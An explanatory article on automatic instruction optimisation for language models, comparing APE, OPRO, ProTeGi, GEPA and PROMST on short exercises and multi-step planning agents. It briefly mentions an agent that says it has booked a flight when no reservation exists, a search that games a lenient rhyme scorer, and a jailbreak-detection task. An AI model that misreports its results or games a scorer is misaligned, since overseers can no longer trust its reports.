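# Why automatic instruction optimisation is harder for planning, refinement and interactive tasks than for short ones

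## What instruction optimisation is and how a search runs

Instruction optimisation is the automatic search for the instruction wording that makes a language model score best on some kind of task. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for each possible next token from the text so far and picking one. An instruction is the reusable text that a developer gives the model before each task. For example, "Translate the following sentence into French" is an instruction, and the sentence that follows is the task. For an airline's booking assistant, the instruction may be several pages of rules about refunds, baggage and tone, while the task is each customer's request.

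Developers first improved instructions by hand, through trial and error. From about 2022, researchers began to automate this process and showed that it works on short tasks with one correct answer, such as changing the form of a word or translating it. Progress is harder when a model has to plan over many steps, revise its work or deal with a customer. Much of the difficulty comes from how little information each attempt provides and how many resources it uses.

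### Why the wording matters

The model receives the instruction and the task as one stream of tokens, and the instruction works by changing the probabilities of what comes next. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as an approximate Bayesian predictor, and a prompt as evidence about what kind of text is coming. The model's prediction is a weighted average over the many sources of text it was trained on, and the text so far sets the weights. The paper's toy case is a network trained on flips of coins with every possible bias. If the input starts with a run of mostly tails, the network predicts as it should for a coin that favours tails.

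The theory also implies limits on what a prompt can do. Suppose the target is a mixture of two coins, one landing heads a fifth of the time and the other four fifths. Adding more flips to the prompt only concentrates probability on a single bias, so no sequence of flips prepares the network properly for both. A prompt also cannot make the network perform a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in its training data. Both cases require changing the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. It is uncertain how far these limits apply to the largest models, since nobody can say exactly what their training data covered.

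If prompts worked purely as evidence about the task, two prompts with the same meaning ought to do equally well. Often they don't. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, trace this to the model's internal representations. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that stand for two such prompts inside the network, and y the correct next token. To a first approximation,

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

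The right-hand side is small if the network maps equivalent inputs to nearby vectors, as image classifiers tend to. In the language models that Liu and Chu examined, the distance between the two vectors grew from layer to layer. A loose upper bound allows a difference without guaranteeing one, but the sensitivity fell when they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. Their models had at most four billion parameters, but in *Brittlebench* (2026), commercial frontier models also lost accuracy when the prompt's form changed but its meaning didn't.

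Wording also matters because it can carry information. "Look up the fare rules before offering a refund" gives the model a procedure it might not have followed otherwise. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) argues that this role has become more important. Early searches mainly looked for phrases that would draw out knowledge the model already had, but current models follow instructions well enough that a search can add strategies learned from earlier attempts.

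### Why search over text

The usual alternative is to adjust the model's weights, but the makers of many leading models do not give access to them, and retraining tends to need a lot of data. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) usually needs tens of thousands of attempts for a new task, according to *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Retraining can also damage abilities the model had before. An instruction is easy to replace, and a person can read it, find the bad rule and delete it. However, the model has to process the whole instruction again for every task, so an instruction that grows with each lesson makes every later call slower and more expensive.

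### The objective

Write p for an instruction and x for a task from the population one cares about. Let model(p) be the target model, the one that carries out the task, working under instruction p. A scoring rule R grades what it does on x. The search looks for the p that maximises

J(p) = E[R(model(p), x)]

where E stands for the average over tasks, and over the model's own randomness, since the same input can give different outputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, use essentially this formula to cover the whole field. R might be 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, or the share of software tests passed, or a grade from a second model. The weights stay fixed throughout.

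J is hard to maximise for two reasons. First, training a model relies on gradients, which show how to adjust each weight, but text is discrete and has no gradient, and with a commercial model the searcher usually sees only outputs. The search therefore has to work by trying instructions and scoring the results. Second, J can only be estimated, by averaging scores over a limited sample of tasks. If an instruction has a true success rate of 60% and we test it once on each of 50 tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about seven percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements we would like to detect.

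Agrawal and colleagues therefore define the problem as maximising J using at most B rollouts. A rollout is one complete run of the system on one task, including the scoring. Whatever the budget, a search can help only if there is headroom, meaning the gain that a better instruction could still bring for a given model and task. If the model already succeeds nearly always, or fails because it lacks an ability that no text can supply, the best possible instruction will score about the same as the first draft.

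### The loop

Nearly all methods repeat the same cycle of proposing candidate instructions, running them, scoring them and keeping the best. The candidates usually come from an optimiser model, which may be the target model itself or a stronger one. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small version of this cycle. It splits 100 to 300 example tasks equally into training and validation sets.

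1. Run the target model on the training tasks under the current instruction, and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Put the instruction and those failures into a meta-prompt, a text that asks the optimiser model for revised versions.
3. Run each revised version on the validation tasks and keep the highest scorer.
4. Repeat, for three rounds at most.
5. Run the winner once on a separate test set.

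That last set consists of held-out tasks, which the search never uses. They are needed because a high validation score can be partly luck. Among twenty candidates of equal quality, the one with the top validation score got it by chance, and that score overstates how well it will do on new tasks. An optimiser model can also write rules that fit only the particular examples it saw. Both cause overfitting, where gains on the tasks used in the search do not carry over to new ones.

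The methods differ most in how they produce candidate instructions, which *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. In sampling, which APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) uses, the optimiser model receives a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and generates many instructions that could have produced those outputs. The program keeps the instructions that score well. In editing from scores, which OPRO (Optimization by Prompting) uses, the optimiser model receives earlier instructions with their scores and writes a new one intended to score higher. The scores show which instructions did well, but not why. In reflection, a model also reads what happened in the failed attempts, describes what went wrong and proposes a change. ProTeGi does this with batches of wrong answers and calls the criticisms "textual gradients", while GEPA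 uses records of longer runs.

Vassilyev and colleagues rely heavily on the comparison with gradients, but they call it functional rather than formal and note that a written diagnosis of a failure can be wrong, vague or contradictory. Even a confident diagnosis is therefore a hypothesis, which the scoring step tests.

Testing also accounts for most of the cost. Eight candidates on 50 tasks over ten rounds come to 4,000 rollouts. If each rollout is one short question and answer, the search makes 4,000 calls to the target model; if each takes thirty calls, it makes 120,000. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) proposes generating new candidates from any candidate that passes a small local check, before validating it in full. The search can then try more ideas for the same money, but some of them will be based on candidates that have had little testing.

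### When the output is a trajectory

An agent is a model that acts over several steps, using tools or another environment and receiving the result of each action. The harness is the code around the model that supplies tools and memory and controls when the model gets its next turn. A trajectory is the record of a rollout, including its messages, actions, tool results and final score.

At step t the model receives the instruction p, the task x and the history hₜ of everything so far, and produces an action aₜ. The environment returns an observation oₜ₊₁, which joins the history. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is then a product over its steps:

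P(τ | p, x) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | p, x, hₜ) · P(oₜ₊₁ | x, hₜ, aₜ)

The probability of every action depends on the instruction, so a sentence meant to fix step twelve can also disrupt step three, which was fine.

An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so a new instruction changes which situations the agent reaches as well as how it acts in them. On a short task, the instruction doesn't affect the inputs. Suppose a booking agent searches for flights badly and also mishandles payment. A rule that fixes the payment problem won't improve the score if the agent never reaches a payment page, so a search that keeps only improvements will discard the rule. Errors also accumulate. If each of twenty steps has an independent 95% chance of going right and a single error is fatal, the agent succeeds in about 36% of runs. Real agents recover from some errors, so this is a worst case, but it shows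 how a small error rate at each step can largely determine the final score.

That score usually comes only at the end, and it may depend on something that cannot be determined from the agent's final message. In the flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A zero after a twenty-step run does not identify the bad step, let alone the sentence in the instruction that encouraged it, and working these out is called credit assignment.

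Reflection is the main tool for learning more from a run than its score shows. A model that reads the whole trajectory can notice, for example, that the agent cancelled the old ticket before checking whether the new one was available. Agrawal and colleagues add that graders often discard useful text when they compute a score, as when a test program reduces a compiler's error message to a zero. They suggest passing the message to the reflecting model as well. But more text does not always add information. Vassilyev and colleagues warn that a reflecting model that considers every event equally spends its effort on noise, and that rewriting the instruction after one unusual failure can send the search back and forth without progress.

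When a task involves a customer, developers can't run thousands of experimental conversations with real people, so they use a user simulator, which is a second language model given a description of the customer and their goal. The information the simulator gives depends on what the agent asks, and its replies also vary randomly. Two runs of the same instruction on the same task can therefore end differently even if the agent behaves sensibly in both, so each score is a less reliable measure of the instruction's quality.

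### Instructions, outputs and weights

Words like "refinement", "feedback" and "self-improvement" are used for several procedures that differ in what stays changed after the task is over. Suppose the booking agent has cancelled a non-refundable ticket. In instruction optimisation, a developer or an optimiser model adds a rule to the instruction, and the rule applies to every later customer. The agent can instead notice the mistake and try to rescue this booking, but this revises only one output and leaves the agent unchanged for the next customer. The developer can also train the weights on many such cases, which changes the model itself but produces no written rule to inspect.

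Self-Refine, in which one model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, is a form of output revision. Reflexion is a borderline case between output revision and instruction optimisation. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the agent attempts a task several times and keeps verbal lessons from its earlier tries. A higher score on the fifth attempt shows that retrying with notes helps on that task, but not whether the notes would help on a different one. Once a developer adds the notes to the prompts for new tasks, they serve as instructions, and held-out tasks are the right test for them.

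The categories mix in practice, which makes gains easy to misattribute. If an instruction tells the model to check its work three times, its advantage over another instruction comes partly from extra revision rather than better guidance. Allowing both the same number of revisions separates the two effects. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, distinguish a system's textual parameters, its prompts, from numerical ones such as weights, and describe methods that alternate between improving the prompts and training the weights. The harness can also affect the score. If the agent gets a better search tool along with a new instruction, a higher score doesn't show which change caused the gain.

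## Short single-step tasks: string manipulation, translation and similar exercises

Automatic instruction search first worked well on exercises that a language model can finish in a single reply. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) put together 24 of them. They include finding the second letter of a word (cat → a), translating a word into Spanish (game → juego), forming plurals, adding numbers, finding rhymes and judging the sentiment of a film review. The paper tested whether a model could work out the instruction from examples alone. Each prompt began "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", listed the inputs with the friend's outputs, and ended with "The instruction was" for the model to complete.

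Honovich and colleagues graded each instruction by its execution accuracy, which is how well a model did on 100 held-out inputs when given the instruction without any examples. Instructions from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, averaged 43.6, while instructions that people wrote from the same kind of examples averaged 66.4. Some of InstructGPT's failures were nearly right. For plurals it wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which fails on "box". For opposites it wrote "Reverse the input", which could equally mean spelling the word backwards.

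Each of these was the model's single most probable answer, and nothing checked it before the final grading. APE adds that check.

### How APE searches

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used InstructGPT as both the optimiser model and the target model. For each task, their method, APE, gives the optimiser model five example pairs, says that a friend produced them by following an instruction, and has the model complete the text with that instruction. APE samples 50 completions by default. Sampling is random, so the completions differ in wording, and some describe different tasks altogether. A variant for models that can fill gaps puts the blank earlier in the text, after "I instructed my friend to".

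APE then scores each candidate by its execution accuracy on training pairs. Zhou and colleagues also tried log P(A | p, Q), the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer A given the instruction p and the input Q. This softer score can distinguish between two poor instructions that both get every answer wrong. But execution accuracy predicted test performance better, so they made it the default.

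Filtering reduces the number of calls by directing most of them to candidates that still have a chance of winning. Every candidate first runs on a small random subset of the training pairs. Those that score above a threshold run on a fresh subset, which updates their average score. This repeats until only a few candidates remain, and those run on the whole training set.

In an optional last step, resampling, the model paraphrases the best candidates and the paraphrases are scored too. This raised the pool's average quality for about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues left resampling out of their default settings. On these tasks the first batch usually already contained a good instruction, and the search only had to identify it.

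### From examples to a chosen instruction

For the second-letter task, one set of examples included ribbon → i, sequel → e and weapon → e. All three also fit the rule "write the first vowel". Honovich and colleagues found that five examples usually resolve this kind of ambiguity. Scoring helps with the remaining cases, because a candidate instruction to write the first vowel will fail if the training pairs include a word like "apple".

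Zhou and colleagues also let other models propose the candidates, while InstructGPT still carried out the task. These are the best second-letter instructions from four of them, leaving out the fragments of example pairs that OPT-175B added:

| Model that proposed it | Instruction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | "input a word and output the second letter of the word" | 0.87 |
| Codex | "write the second letter of the input" | 0.77 |
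| OPT-175B | "Find the input that is missing a letter" | 0.28 |
| GLM-130B | "find the letter on each of its inputs" | 0.22 |

The top two instructions mean the same thing but differ by ten points. The bottom two describe the wrong task or no clear task, and filtering could not have helped if the pool had held nothing better. The 0.87 slightly overstates the search's typical result, because the paper lists the instruction with the best test accuracy. The average over five repeats of the search was 0.80, about three points above the human instruction.

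Translation was similar. Given pairs like game → juego, APE produced the instruction "write a Spanish word for each English word", which scored 0.86. For German, the best instruction was "to use the German cognate for each word", which scored 0.82. A cognate is a word with a shared origin, such as "Haus" for "house". Many English words have no German cognate with the same meaning, so the instruction is wrong if taken literally. It presumably worked because it specified which language to produce, and the model could already translate.

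### The comparison with human instructions

On all 24 tasks, APE matched or beat the human reference instructions, which Honovich and colleagues had checked by hand. Its interquartile mean (the average after dropping the top and bottom quarter of scores) was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions.

The count of 24 depends on some tuning. An earlier version of APE reached human level on 19 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then changed the number of candidates and examples and reran the other five. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.80 at finding a word's second letter and from 0.13 to 0.61 at picking the animals out of a list. On three of the five tasks, APE still scored below the human instruction by 0.01 or less, and Zhou and colleagues count these as ties. This is fair evidence that the search can replace a competent person on such tasks, but a user with a new task would not know the best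 settings in advance.

The chosen instructions also transferred poorly between models. When Zhou and colleagues gave InstructGPT's instructions to the older GPT-3, accuracy dropped sharply, and GPT-3's instructions did badly on InstructGPT.

### Why the search works here

Testing an instruction on one example takes one short model call. In their cost analysis, Zhou and colleagues scored 250 instructions on ten examples each, or 2,500 calls per task.

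The examples are independent. The model's answer for the second letter of "ribbon" has no effect on its answer for "weapon", so chance errors average out as the sample grows. Credit assignment is also simple because the model takes only one step.

Short instructions are easier to find by sampling. Fifty attempts can cover many of the sensible ways to ask for the second letter of a word, but would cover almost none of the ways to write several pages of airline rules. Honovich and colleagues expected more trouble with longer instructions, such as detailed guidelines for people who label data, because a handful of examples determines less of their content.

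The scorer has to be accurate, and in the rhyming task it was too lenient. Four of the five instructions that APE selected were to repeat the input word in capitals or with a capital first letter. They scored 0.99 or 1.00 because the scorer accepted a word as a rhyme for itself. The only instruction to write an actual rhyme scored 0.55. A scorer can also be too strict. "To write a synonym for each input" is a good instruction, but it scored 0.22, probably because the answer key held only some of the acceptable synonyms.

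Finally, the model must already be able to do the task. Honovich and colleagues checked this beforehand by showing models five examples and asking them to answer a sixth. Accuracy was at least 80% on most tasks.

These conditions also decided which tasks entered APE's second test. Zhou and colleagues started from the 212 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection, and kept 21. They dropped tasks without multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, tasks with fewer than 150 examples, tasks where no single instruction fitted every example, and tasks they couldn't solve themselves within an hour. APE still did worse than the default human prompt on four of the remaining tasks. On a set of linguistics puzzles, both prompts scored zero, which on this scale means random guessing, so either the model lacked the ability or neither prompt elicited it.

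### Two other ways to propose candidates

OPRO uses the scores of earlier instructions to write new ones. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the optimiser the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, plus three example tasks. It wrote eight new instructions per step, for up to 200 steps. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and they tested each candidate on about 260 of them. A full search therefore makes more than 400,000 calls to the target model, which is practical only because each call is short.

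With Google's PaLM 2-L as the target, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set. The best human-written phrase, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8%. With text-bison as the target, the best instruction it found scored 68.5%, only three points above the best human-written phrase.

Small changes in wording had large effects. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. APE's best phrase for maths, a longer variant of "Let's think step by step", had beaten the original by two to three points on InstructGPT, but on PaLM 2-L it scored 58.8%, thirteen points below the original.

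OPRO also depends on whether the optimiser model can recognise a pattern in the scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested the method with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and with Gemini Pro. According to the summary of the results in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), the smaller models had difficulty using a long history.

ProTeGi uses wrong answers to revise an instruction. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) ran the current instruction on 64 examples, showed a model the mistakes four at a time, and asked for reasons the instruction could have caused them. The model edited the instruction to address each reason and paraphrased the results. The four best candidates went on to the next round.

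To choose those four cheaply, ProTeGi treats each candidate as a slot machine with an unknown payout. It keeps testing whichever candidate has the highest value of

Q + c · √(log t / N)

where Q is the candidate's average score so far, N the number of tests it has had, t the current time step and c a constant. The second term is large for candidates with few tests, so a promising newcomer gets a fair trial before the search drops it.

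Pryzant and colleagues tested this method on four yes-or-no classification tasks, including hate speech and sarcasm detection. It outperformed the starting instruction by an average of 15.3% and an APE-style search by 3.9%. Test scores peaked after about three steps, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting or of the search getting stuck near a local optimum.

Some of the criticisms were also misleading. One task was to detect attempts to bypass an AI system's protections, and the model had missed a message asking about child grooming techniques. The criticism was that the instruction focused too narrowly on bypass attempts. The edited instruction asked whether a message was about grooming, which is a different task.

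### Short tasks in 2026

Later optimisers add many components to this recipe. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) removed them to find out how much they contribute, leaving a simple search close to APE.

The first comparison was with StablePrompt, which also trains the optimiser model's weights by reinforcement learning so that it writes higher-scoring instructions. Both versions used a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model throughout. On six standard classification datasets, the simple search averaged 77.1% at a computing cost of $1.93 per run, and the trained version averaged 76.7% at $5.96. On the 24 instruction-induction tasks, training helped, with the trained version scoring 48.7% against 44.3% after 30 passes through the data. The simple search closed the gap when it ran for 100 passes, and still cost less ($5.90 against $9.98). This shows that more sampling can make up for the training,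 but Chen did not give the trained version the same extra passes, so it does not show that the two would score equally if both had them.

The second comparison, with GEPA, the method that reflects on records of failed runs, covered six harder benchmarks using GPT-4.1-mini. Both methods averaged 61.1%, but the simple search used fewer than half as many rollouts. GEPA scored higher on mathematics and on questions that require several searches, while the simple search scored higher where the main difficulty was following precise instructions. Chen did not test tasks with tools or long interactions.

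The audit also found large differences between validation and test scores. On IFBench, a test of following exact formatting rules, the winning instruction scored 96.7% on validation tasks and 51.5% on test tasks. Chen attributes such gaps to choosing an instruction that scored well by luck on a small sample. Luck can explain only part of this 45-point gap, because with at least 15 validation tasks and a few dozen equally good candidates, it would add roughly 25 points at most. The validation tasks were probably easier as well.

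Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, looked at what happens with very little data: 30 training problems, 50 test problems, and three rounds of three candidates each, with GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were multi-step arithmetic and logic puzzles. These are the average arithmetic scores over five repeats:

| Instruction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed, with maths-specific reasoning steps | 70.0% |
| Fixed, plain starting instruction | 62.4% |
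| After OPRO | 62.4% |
| After Self-Refine | 62.4% |
| After MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA | 46.4% |
| After GEPA | 34.0% |

OPRO and Self-Refine returned the starting instruction unchanged every time, and the two methods based on analysing failures made it worse. Singh concludes that scores alone are not enough to improve an instruction. That conclusion is harsh on OPRO, which was limited to nine candidates here but allowed 1,600 in its original experiments.

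The drop to 34.0% should also be interpreted with caution. Singh attributes it to overfitting to 30 problems, but in the one search whose training scores the paper lists, GEPA's starting instruction scored 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, or the search may have run the model differently from the final test. The paper also lists a training score of 41.7%, which it acknowledges is impossible with 30 problems. A safer conclusion is that, with so few examples, a well-written fixed instruction is worth trying first, because it requires no search and may score higher.

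Singh reports one clear success. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, acting as a phone assistant, had to call a cab-booking tool for any transport request. It did so 5% of the time at first and 95% after two rounds. However, the choice of tasks has the same problem as the rhyming example, because booking a cab was the right answer to all 20 requests and an instruction to always book one would have scored perfectly.

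Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined individual edits, where an earlier "coin flip" study had asked which whole runs succeed. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive instructions from the DSPy optimiser, across five models and 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every instruction on 12 features, such as redundant information or prompts to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature they compared edits that increased it with edits that didn't:

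Δ = Σ wᵢTᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢTᵢ − Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is the change in accuracy after edit i, and Tᵢ is 1 if the edit increased the feature and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ corrects for optimisers making some edits more often in some situations, such as when the earlier instruction was short.

Two of 60 such comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, both on a string task in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Edits that encouraged the model to monitor its reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 percentage points, and edits that added redundant information were associated with a loss of 6.0 points. The second finding is harder to interpret because instructions with more words were associated with gains on the same task.

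In a separate analysis of inserted phrases, reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points in mathematics, mostly on one of the two datasets. Demands for brevity or simplicity were associated with a loss of 8.3 points on logic tasks. Accuracy on the maths tasks started at 97% on average, so a search could raise it by only about 3 points but could lower it much further.

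None of this proves that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add reminders when an instruction is already doing badly, and it often changes several things at once. Gong and Wen tested the effect of an edit directly in one small experiment, with a seven-billion-parameter model and 25 questions per task. Adding a structured step-by-step format raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 60% on maths, and from 0% to 4%, or one correct answer, on the last-letter task.

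## Planning tasks: moving boxes, household chores and travel plans

APE, OPRO and ProTeGi search for instructions that work in a single reply. In *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on agents that move boxes around a warehouse, do household chores and use websites, and compared them with a new method, PROMST. The researchers give three reasons why such tasks are harder. First, the instructions are longer, usually over 300 tokens, so it is harder for an optimiser model to identify which part led to an error. Second, the effect of a single step is hard to judge. Third, people differ in how they want a task done. For example, one user may care most about speed and another about avoiding collisions.

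### One score for thirty steps

If each step has the same independent probability p of going right and a single error makes the whole run fail, a thirty-step run succeeds with probability p³⁰. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate that the success rate drops to one half at ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Success at each step | Success over thirty steps | Steps until success falls to one half |
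|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 69 |

An instruction that raises p from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error rate at each step and adds 19 points to the final score, which a search on 50 tasks has a fair chance of detecting. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 also halves the error rate, but the agent still fails nearly every time. On 50 tasks, we would expect successes to rise from none to two. When the agent starts out weak, an instruction can therefore make it much more reliable at each step while barely changing the final score.

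In practice the error rate changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and had the models keep a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no errors had fallen below half. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, models made more errors of their own later on. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. For agents that do show it, one error near the start of a run may lead to many later ones.

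A final failure doesn't show which step was at fault, and current models often can't find that step even when they read the whole run. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, define the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and tested models on 184 failed runs with that step marked. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered five films instead of six. Three recent models, reading each run once, named the exact step in 15–18% of runs and came within three steps in 61–73%. The DeFA method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how each suspicious step affected the outcome. It found the exact step in 49–53% of runs, but even its best version found it in only 17% of runs with 33 or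 more steps.

These figures depend on which runs are tested. On a second benchmark, with shorter runs and deliberately planted errors, a single reading found the right step about 70% of the time. There may also be no single right step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that asking for one is often ill-posed. A run could, for instance, fail because of two errors that would each have been harmless alone.

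Comparing successful runs with failed ones doesn't always show which actions mattered. In *HGM-Dual* (2026), a travel-planning agent used its tool for choosing trains and flights in all 26 runs that passed and all 34 that failed, so using the tool doesn't explain the difference. An action's value can also depend on what follows. In a science-lab task from *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), the agent has to focus on a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen. The first action is necessary, but the agent still fails if it gets the second one wrong.

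Better diagnosis seems to produce better instructions. Deng and colleagues used DeFA in a system that uses past runs to revise a guide to spreadsheet work. Accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's own failure analysis. A six-point difference on 100 tasks could be chance, but DeFA did better in all four comparisons.

Long runs also multiply the number of model calls needed for testing. Trying 100 candidates on 50 tasks takes 5,000 calls if each task has one step and 150,000 if each has thirty. Later calls in a run require more computation, because the model has to read the history so far.

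### How PROMST searches

PROMST relies on a person for part of the diagnosis, because someone must write a short list of errors that a program can detect, with a feedback message for each, before the search begins. Some errors can occur in every environment, such as a reply in the wrong format, an agent that keeps repeating itself, or a run that exceeds its limit on calls. Others are specific to a task, such as two robots colliding or an agent visiting goals in the wrong order. When the program detects an error, it ends the run and usually adds the agent's last reply to the message. The optimiser model then receives information about where the run stopped and which rule the agent broke.

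This solves only part of the credit-assignment problem. A robot can make a legal move that blocks another robot ten steps later. No rule covers the move, so the feedback may show only that the agent got stuck.

PROMST draws up to ten of the messages at random, so frequent errors are more likely to be included, and groups them by type. The optimiser model summarises the changes needed to address each group. In a separate call, it uses these summaries, the current instruction and that instruction's ancestors to write a new version. The summaries help with the length problem because the model can revise a long instruction from a short list of faults, without analysing the raw messages at the same time.

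The search begins with 20 variations on a human-written instruction. Each later generation adds up to eight variations on each of the five best instructions found so far. The search stops after three generations without improvement.

To reduce the cost of testing, PROMST tries to reject poor candidates before running them. From the fourth generation on, it trains a small language model to predict an instruction's score from its text, using the instructions it has already tested as examples. It trains five such predictors, each on a random four-fifths of the examples, and measures their errors on the rest. A new candidate goes on to testing if

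mean prediction + variance of the predictions + average prediction error ≥ 0.8 × best score so far

Suppose the best score so far is 0.60, which puts the threshold at 0.48. A candidate with a mean prediction of 0.40, a variance of 0.01 and an average error of 0.05 reaches 0.46, so PROMST drops it. If the average error were 0.10, the sum would be 0.51 and PROMST would test the candidate. Because uncertainty raises the sum, a bad prediction is less likely to eliminate a good instruction. The variance term probably matters little in practice, because five predictions that typically differ from their mean by 0.1 have a variance of only 0.01. With 50 tasks of thirty steps, each rejection avoids 1,500 calls.

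Preferences enter through the score. Normally this is the share of sub-goals that the agent completes, such as boxes delivered, so a run that fails halfway still provides some information. To account for something the user dislikes, PROMST can subtract a penalty:

S′ = S − λc

S is the ordinary score, c is the number of collisions or steps, and λ, which someone still has to choose, sets how much c matters. In one box-moving environment, instructions with higher ordinary scores tended to cause more collisions. When Chen and colleagues continued the search with modified scores, the new instructions generally did better on the modified scores and slightly worse on the ordinary one.

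### What PROMST achieved

The tests covered 11 environments. In WebArena the agent uses websites, in ALFWorld it does chores in a simulated house, and in ScienceWorld it carries out school science tasks. In BoxNet1, BoxNet2, BoxLift and Warehouse, robots work together to move or lift boxes. In the two Gridworlds, a robot visits goals while avoiding obstacles, and in the second it must visit them in order. Blocksworld involves stacking blocks, and Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane.

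Chen and colleagues compared PROMST with six other methods. The table shows the share of sub-goals completed under the original human instruction, the best instruction from the other six methods, and the best from PROMST. GPT-4 was the optimiser model throughout.

| Environment | GPT-3.5: human | GPT-3.5: best rival | GPT-3.5: PROMST | GPT-4: human | GPT-4: best rival | GPT-4: PROMST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
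| Blocksworld | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ALFWorld | 0.075 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Warehouse | 0.00 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Gridworld2 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gridworld1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| WebArena | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

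With GPT-3.5, the average score over all 11 environments was 0.13 for the human instructions, 0.27 for PromptAgent, the best competing method overall, and 0.32 for PROMST. With GPT-4, the averages were 0.51, 0.61 and 0.69. The GPT-4 averages leave out BoxLift, where GPT-4 had a perfect score from the start and could not improve.

PROMST scored below a rival method in ScienceWorld, Warehouse and Gridworld2 with GPT-3.5, and in WebArena and Gridworld1 with GPT-4. Three environments (BoxLift, Blocksworld and BoxNet1) accounted for about two-thirds of its lead over PromptAgent with GPT-3.5. The tables give single scores without error bars, so a gap of 0.02 in either direction means little.

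On the Warehouse task, no method got GPT-3.5 above a score of 0.04, but PROMST raised GPT-4 from 0.16 to 0.51. GPT-3.5 may have lacked the ability to coordinate the robots, or it may have failed so early in most runs that better and worse instructions scored about the same. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Partial credit also makes the results look better than they would be for a user. In BoxLift, GPT-3.5 with PROMST completed 90% of the sub-goals but finished the whole task only 31% of the time. A more recent model, GPT-5.4, shows a similar gap in *PlanningBench* (2026). Its plans passed 92% of the checks on average, but passed every check in only 63% of tasks.

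The comparison was also uneven, because the competing methods didn't have the human-written rules. Chen and colleagues tested each part's contribution by removing it. Without human feedback, scores were much lower in all four environments they tried. Without the summaries, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.30 to 0.23 in ALFWorld and from 0.90 to 0.85 in BoxLift. With the score predictor, the search found better instructions in fewer generations.

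The exact wording of the feedback mattered little. In BoxLift, the score was 0.93 with paraphrased messages and 0.97 with randomly varied ones, compared with 0.90 for the original wording. But it fell to 0.73 when the messages left out the agent's faulty reply. The person writing the rules therefore doesn't need to be good at prompting, as long as the feedback shows the optimiser model what the agent did.

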